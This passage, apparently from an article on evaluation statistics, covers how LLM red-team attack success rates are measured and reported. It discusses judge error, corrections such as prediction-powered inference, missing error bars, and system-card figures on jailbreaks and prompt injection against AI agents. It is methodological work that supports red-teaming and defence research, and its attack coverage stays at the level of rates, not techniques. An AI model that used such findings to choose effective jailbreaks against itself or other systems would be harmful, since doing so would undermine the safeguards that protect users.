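A red team can also express the judge's unreliability as a range. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Scanners Lie* for Garak, a popular open-source program that automatically runs many attacks on a model. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models across 25 attack categories, with up to 100 prompts per category. They then compared Garak's own judges, most of which follow fixed rules such as searching for certain words, with a language model acting as the judge.

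Garak's fixed-rule judges and a language-model judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Erez and colleagues used a second language model to check the verdicts in those 22 categories. It agreed with Garak's judges 72% of the time and with the language-model judge 89% of the time, though Garak's judges did better in four categories.

They then gave each success rate a margin of plus or minus (1 − accuracy), where accuracy is the share of verdicts that matched the checking model's. A judge with 89% accuracy gets a margin of 11 points, and the largest margin they report is 33. The reasoning is that if two judges disagree on 11% of a set of responses, the success rates they produce for that set can't differ by more than 11 points.

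This range is not a confidence interval, because it has no coverage rate, ignores the number of prompts, and does not account for how results would vary on new prompts. For a 50% success rate on 100 prompts, sampling error alone adds about 10 points either way. Near 0%, the range can include negative rates, as the normal approximation does. It is also wider than necessary for responses that the checking model has already checked, since the team could report that model's own rate instead. The range is more useful for later scans that run only the cheaper judge, provided that the judge's accuracy stays the same. The checking model also makes mistakes, matching a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses, with ten false positives and four false negatives.

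### Correcting the judge with human labels

If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the observed rate. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models as judges, with intervals that allow for uncertainty in both the results and the estimated error rates. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study how to test whether a failure rate is below a safety threshold. They found that practical methods perform much worse than an ideal one that knows the judge's error rates exactly.

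The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so errors in the other figures grow when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can also make a comparison worse when teams take the tempting shortcut of measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every model. In one of its examples, with biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction.

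The same thing happens with the HarmBench classifier in the study by Wan and colleagues. Its uncorrected rates are 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while the human labels give 4.2% and 5.0%, the opposite order. Correcting the classifier's rates with its overall TPR and FPR gives 6.9% and 2.4%, which widens the gap between the models without fixing their order.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) avoids this if the team labels a sample for each model. People label a small random sample of the responses, and the judge assesses all of them. In the version that Fiedler describes, the estimate is

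human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose people find 4 successes in a random sample of 100 responses, and the judge flags 7 in the same sample and 6% of the other responses. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4 + (6 − 7) = 3%. The judge's rate was three points too high in the sample people labelled, so the method subtracts three points from its rate on the other responses. With λ = 0, the estimate is the 4% from the human labels alone. The method sets λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets little weight.

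The gain over using the human labels alone depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Arawjo gives the equivalent number of human labels as

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)),

for n labels among N responses. With 100 labels on the 1,040 responses of Wan and colleagues, the best GPT-4o judge would make the sample worth about 250 labels. OpenAI Moderation would raise it only to about 104. Arawjo considers a judge worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor if it is below 0.2.

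Even when a judge agrees well with people, its verdicts still need the correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the judge and the human labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. About 37% of the time, tests on the uncorrected verdicts still found a difference that did not exist. Kappa doesn't show whether the judge's remaining errors favour one model.

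### Too few labels for a rare success

PPI needs a random sample, because labelling only the responses that look interesting would misrepresent the judge's errors. The team also can't use the same labels to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then appear more accurate on the sample than it is on other responses. The 15-item minimum in Arawjo's software also applies to human labels, and the paper recommends at least 30 labels for each model or attack.

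Thirty labelled responses are often too few for red teams. At the overall success rate of 4.6% in the study by Wan and colleagues, a random sample of 30 responses has a 24% chance of containing no successes. If the judge also flags none of them, PPI makes no correction, as if the judge were perfect. Yet by the one-sided formula for zero successes, 30 correctly rejected failures are compatible with a false positive rate of up to 9.5%. Showing that this rate is below 1% takes 299 correctly rejected failures, the same number of failures needed to show that an attack's success rate is below 1%. When the judge agrees perfectly with the labels, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary responses to the labelled sample, one that the judge wrongly flags and one that it misses, and disclosing this.

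When successes are rare, a team can instead read every response that the judge flags, as Beyer and colleagues recommend. Llama Guard 3 flagged 65 of the 1,040 responses, and 20 of those were false alarms. Reading all 65 would have left 45 successes, a rate of 4.3%, close to the 4.6% found by labelling every response. This works only with a judge that seldom misses a success. With OpenAI Moderation, the same amount of reading would have left 13 successes, or 1.3%.

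The team can check for missed successes by also labelling a random sample of the 975 responses that Llama Guard did not flag, but this gives only a loose upper limit on how many were missed. If a sample of 100 contained no successes, there could still be about 29 among all 975, and the true success rate could be as high as 7.1%.

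## How red-team results are reported, and why error bars are missing

A reader can calculate a rough interval for a success rate from the numbers of goals, attempts per goal and successes, but papers and safety documents often give only a percentage. It is hard to say how often, because the statistic people usually quote comes from a review of a different kind of paper.

### Where the 16% comes from

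In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce new tests for language models. In 16.0% of them, or about 71 papers, the researchers used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". The reviewers began with 46,114 papers from six major conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An automated screen cut these to 522, and 29 experts read those and chose the final 445.

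That is narrower than "any statistics", and *EvalSafetyGap* keeps the narrower wording when it repeats the figure. The figure counts papers with either an interval or a test, whether or not the method suited the data. It is also weak evidence about red teaming, because only 8.1% of the benchmarks, about 36, dealt with alignment, and a paper that introduces a benchmark may differ from one that uses an old benchmark to try out an attack. The newest papers in the review date from 2024.

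The coding was not perfectly reliable either. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, and their agreement across all 30 questions averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It is probably easier to judge whether a paper has error bars than to answer most of the other questions, such as whether a definition is contested.

Bean and colleagues also found that only 7.0% of the benchmarks chose their items purely by random sampling, and 17.1% used random sampling at least in part. Most of the missing intervals would therefore have relied on a false assumption of random sampling.

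The review by Wan and colleagues is the closest thing to a survey of red-team papers. They searched the main conferences in June 2025, screened 433 papers and kept 76. Of these, 66 report an attack success rate, which shows how heavily the field relies on that metric, and 21 report a harm score. The reviewers recorded each paper's goals, risk categories, definition of harm, judge and metrics, but not whether it had error bars, so the review can't be used to count how many success rates come with an interval. It also leaves out preprints, company reports and jailbreak papers that don't call themselves red teaming.

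Beyer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that safety researchers rarely report uncertainty, a judgement based on their knowledge of the literature rather than a count. They name the o1 paper by Guan and colleagues, whose main comparison they re-analysed, as one of the few exceptions. Wan and colleagues have since reported Wilson intervals for their success rates, as have Pratap and colleagues, who chose them because several of their rates are near 0% or 100%.

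Bare percentages are so common partly because of the software researchers use. According to Arawjo, hardly any tools for running small evaluations quantify uncertainty. Two widely used industry tools, promptfoo and Weave, did not do so in September 2026. Arawjo's earlier tool, ChainForge, draws bar charts without error bars, which Arawjo now says encourages overconfident decisions. Arawjo also suspects that many AI researchers don't know which methods suit small samples.

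### Percentages from system cards

Developers publish success rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Many readers see these rates second-hand, as single percentages in an article or announcement. The examples below, which are not a survey, show how much the interpretation of a rate depends on the missing counts. Readers can sometimes infer something about those counts from the percentage itself.

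VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface had a success rate of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them by the 200th attempt. At least 14 scenarios are needed to produce both percentages, with 11 successes without safeguards and eight with them. If there were 14, the Wilson intervals run from 52% to 92% and from 33% to 79%. Fisher's test then gives a p-value of 0.42, so the safeguards may have made no difference. If there were 140 scenarios with the same success rates, the p-value would be below 0.001. The article also gives a rate of 0% across 200 attempts in a coding environment. If 200 is again the number of attempts per scenario, the number of scenarios isn't clear from this figure.

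A summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card by the agency Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is a share of scenarios, there must have been at least 241 of them. If it is a share of attempts, which seems more likely, there could have been far fewer. With 40 scenarios, 0.41% would be 33 successes in 8,000 attempts. An attacker with 200 attempts would then succeed in 2.5% of scenarios if all 33 successes came from one scenario, but in 82.5% if they came from 33 different ones. In the first case, the clustered standard error would be as large as the rate.

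*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers an evaluation by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute on 19 scenarios. With a single attempt, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. One scenario in 19 is 5.3%, so the 0.1% must be an average over many attempts. It may be very precise for those scenarios, and the improvement is far too large to be luck. But a claim about other scenarios is based on only 19. Even if no attack had worked in any of them, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of similar scenarios in which one would work would extend up to 17.6%.

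OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. It doesn't report the number of results, but a rate of 91.5% requires at least 47. If there were 47 independent results, four requests got through, and the Wilson interval for the share that got through runs from 3% to 20%. With 1,000 results, it would run from 7% to 10%. The difference between the models would be statistically significant in either case, but readers need the count to know how precisely the tests measure how often Astra complies.

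Verbal descriptions of results can be as unclear as percentages. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean a large improvement or a statistically significant one. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 by writing that Mythos "substantially outperforms" an older model on tests of hacking ability.

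### A good statistical plan with bare tables

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that checks each action of an AI agent before the agent can carry it out. Its statistical plan is better than most. It specifies Wilson intervals for the result of an adaptive attack, resampling of whole tasks where several attacks share one, and exact McNemar tests with Holm correction. For every rate, the team records the numerator, the denominator and the number of invalid and failed runs. Yet the main tables contain only percentages, with the lowest in bold. *PACE* acknowledges this and claims no statistically significant difference.

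The headline result is that the defence had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 columns, tied for the lowest in 14 and lost in three. Each column is one type of attack on one model, and all columns count equally, whatever the margin. Some margins are large enough that no significance test is needed. On the benchmark AgentDojo, for example, the defence cut the success rate of the worst attack on GPT-5.6 Luna from 100% to 8.1%.

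On another benchmark, WASP, the reported percentages are consistent with 42 cases per column. With the same GPT model, both WASP columns show two successful attacks against the undefended agent and none against the defended one, a difference with a p-value of 0.49 in each column. One of the defence's three losses is by two successful attacks to one. Another 42 cases could easily reverse results like these, but the total of 62 wins counts narrow wins the same as large ones.

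The same problem affects the experiment in which Li and colleagues switched parts of the defence on and off. It covered 1,167 cases, but only 24 came from WASP, split into two groups. A rate of 8.3% in that part of the table is evidently one success in 12.

One paper on defending AI agents does give an interval for its adaptive attack, which had up to 50 tries at each of 30 targets. The attack succeeded on 21 targets against the undefended agent and on none against the defended one, for which the Wilson interval is 0% to 11.4%. All 30 targets required an action that the user had not authorised, which is what the defence is built to stop. About 40% of AgentDojo's 629 cases don't require such an action, so the upper limit of 11.4% doesn't apply to them.

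### What guidelines ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, already requires authors to fill in a checklist that covers whether the paper reports error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. Under the checklist's guidance, authors should explain what variation the error bars capture and how they calculated them, and should avoid symmetric error bars that reach impossible values, such as negative error rates. But authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and needing too much computation is an accepted one. That reason is weak for a red-team table because, although repeating a whole attack run can take a lot of computation, a Wilson interval needs only the counts that the team already has.

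Arawjo cites proposed government guidelines, from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards institute NIST, that also call for confidence intervals and for steps to reduce the errors of language models used as judges. Arawjo complains that such guidelines often don't specify which methods to use, and that the specific advice available mostly assumes large benchmarks. For example, guidelines for software engineers suggest bootstrap comparisons, which did badly on small samples in Arawjo's simulations.

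Critics of red teaming mostly ask for improvements other than error bars. Wan and colleagues want papers to state their criterion for harm, the judge's instructions and version, and the cutoff for success. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) object to papers that report an attack only at its best settings. They propose also measuring how much success varies across versions of an attack and how much a single version misses. Nguyen and colleagues ask for records of individual attempts and for results at several numbers of attempts.

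These proposals would make success rates easier to interpret, but most don't address sampling error. Running an attack at 20 settings on the same 50 goals shows how much the settings matter, not how the attack would do on other goals. Records of individual attempts are the most useful, because anyone who has them can later calculate a clustered interval or run a paired test.

### The case for small sets and bare numbers

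Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own call for larger sets, starting with the computation required. With its default settings, the attack GCG needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of text through the model) for each goal. That is 12.8 million for 50 goals and about 768 million for the 3,000 goals needed to show that a success rate is below 0.1%. A university group that had to test thousands of goals might never test its idea. Small sets let such groups try many ideas quickly and drop the bad ones.

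This is a good reason to use 50 goals, but not to leave out the interval, which can be calculated from the same results. Using fewer goals also saves less work than it seems to, as Beyer and colleagues point out. If each group picks its own 50 goals, the next group has to rerun all the earlier attacks to make a fair comparison. A fixed subset that everyone shares would reduce the work for both groups.

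Small sets are also enough when effects are large. Beyer and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who showed convincingly with 50 goals that attacks adapted to each model can reach very high success rates. Reporting an interval is still useful in such a case, because it helps readers distinguish this solid result from an unreliable three-point difference in the next row of a table.

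Careful selection can also make up for a small number of questions. Polo and colleagues found that 100 well-chosen questions reliably approximate a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with over 15,000. This approach works less well for attacks because it uses results from earlier models to find the most informative questions, and a new jailbreak may succeed on goals that no earlier attack could reach. An error of a point or two also matters little for a test score of 70%, but it would equal or exceed a success rate of 1%.

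One confirmed success can also be enough for a developer. That is a reason to publish the example or the plain count, but not to rank attacks by success rate.

Beyer and colleagues also note that machine learning has advanced despite poor measurements. Improvements in model design found on one data set have often held up on others. Image generation progressed rapidly while critics complained that its standard metrics did not match human perception. Perhaps red teaming will also progress despite poor measurements.

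Their own introduction contains a less encouraging precedent. Researchers spent a decade trying to protect image classifiers from adversarial attacks, and the problem remains largely unsolved, partly because faulty evaluations obscured which defences worked. The difference may be that anyone can see whether an image generator has improved, while a useless defence looks like a good one until a capable attacker tries to break it. Red teaming is closer to the research on adversarial attacks in this respect. Even if the field sorts good methods from bad over several years, that won't help a developer who has to decide this month whether to release a model.

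The hardest objection to answer is the last one, that even though sampling error is real, an interval can lend false authority to a poor measurement. For the low-resource-language attack on Vicuna, the Wilson interval is 93% to 100% using the search for refusal phrases and 2% to 16% using the Qwen3 judge. Each interval is correct for its own judge, but a reader who saw only the first would feel confident about a rate that is probably far too high. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many comparisons fail for reasons of this kind, and researchers who adopted error bars might believe they had solved the problem.

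The danger is real, but leaving out the interval doesn't reduce it, since "100%" alone looks even more certain than "93% to 100%". Stating next to the interval what it leaves out, and giving a second judge's rate where possible, would help more. The objection is reasonable when a team picks its goals by hand and doesn't mean them to represent a wider population. Then a plain count, such as "15 of our 50 goals", may be the most honest way to report the result.

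### One result, reported twice

Suppose the team in the invented study, with 50 goals and ten attempts at each, also ran the previous model on the same goals. The new model complied at least once on 15 goals and the previous one on 23. The team could announce:

> Our new model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks, with an attack success rate of only 8%, compared with 46% for its predecessor.

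Both percentages are correct, but the 8% is a share of attempts and the 46% is an any-of-10 rate. The new model's any-of-10 rate is 30%, so the real gap is much smaller. The sentence also leaves out the number of goals and the judge, and "significantly" may or may not refer to a test. With the same data, the team could write:

> We wrote 50 harmful requests and sent each one ten times to each model, wrapped in the same jailbreak and at the model's default temperature. The new model complied at least once on 15 requests (30%, 95% Wilson interval 19% to 44%) and the previous model on 23 (46%, interval 33% to 60%). Nine requests succeeded only on the previous model and one only on the new model. The difference is 16 percentage points (Bonett-Price interval 3 to 28, exact McNemar p = 0.02). We planned this comparison in advance and made no others. Of the 500 single attempts on the new model,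 40 succeeded (8%, interval 2% to 14%, clustered by request), half of them on two requests. A language model judged the responses. We read every response it flagged and counted only those we agreed were harmful, but we may have missed successes it did not flag. The intervals apply to other requests we might have written in the same way, but not to other jailbreaks or real attackers' requests. The appendix lists the outcome of every attempt.

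The second version makes a weaker claim, since the true improvement could be as small as three points, but readers can check it. A heatmap has no room for this much detail, but a cell can show "15/50" instead of "30%", which takes little more space and lets readers calculate the interval themselves.
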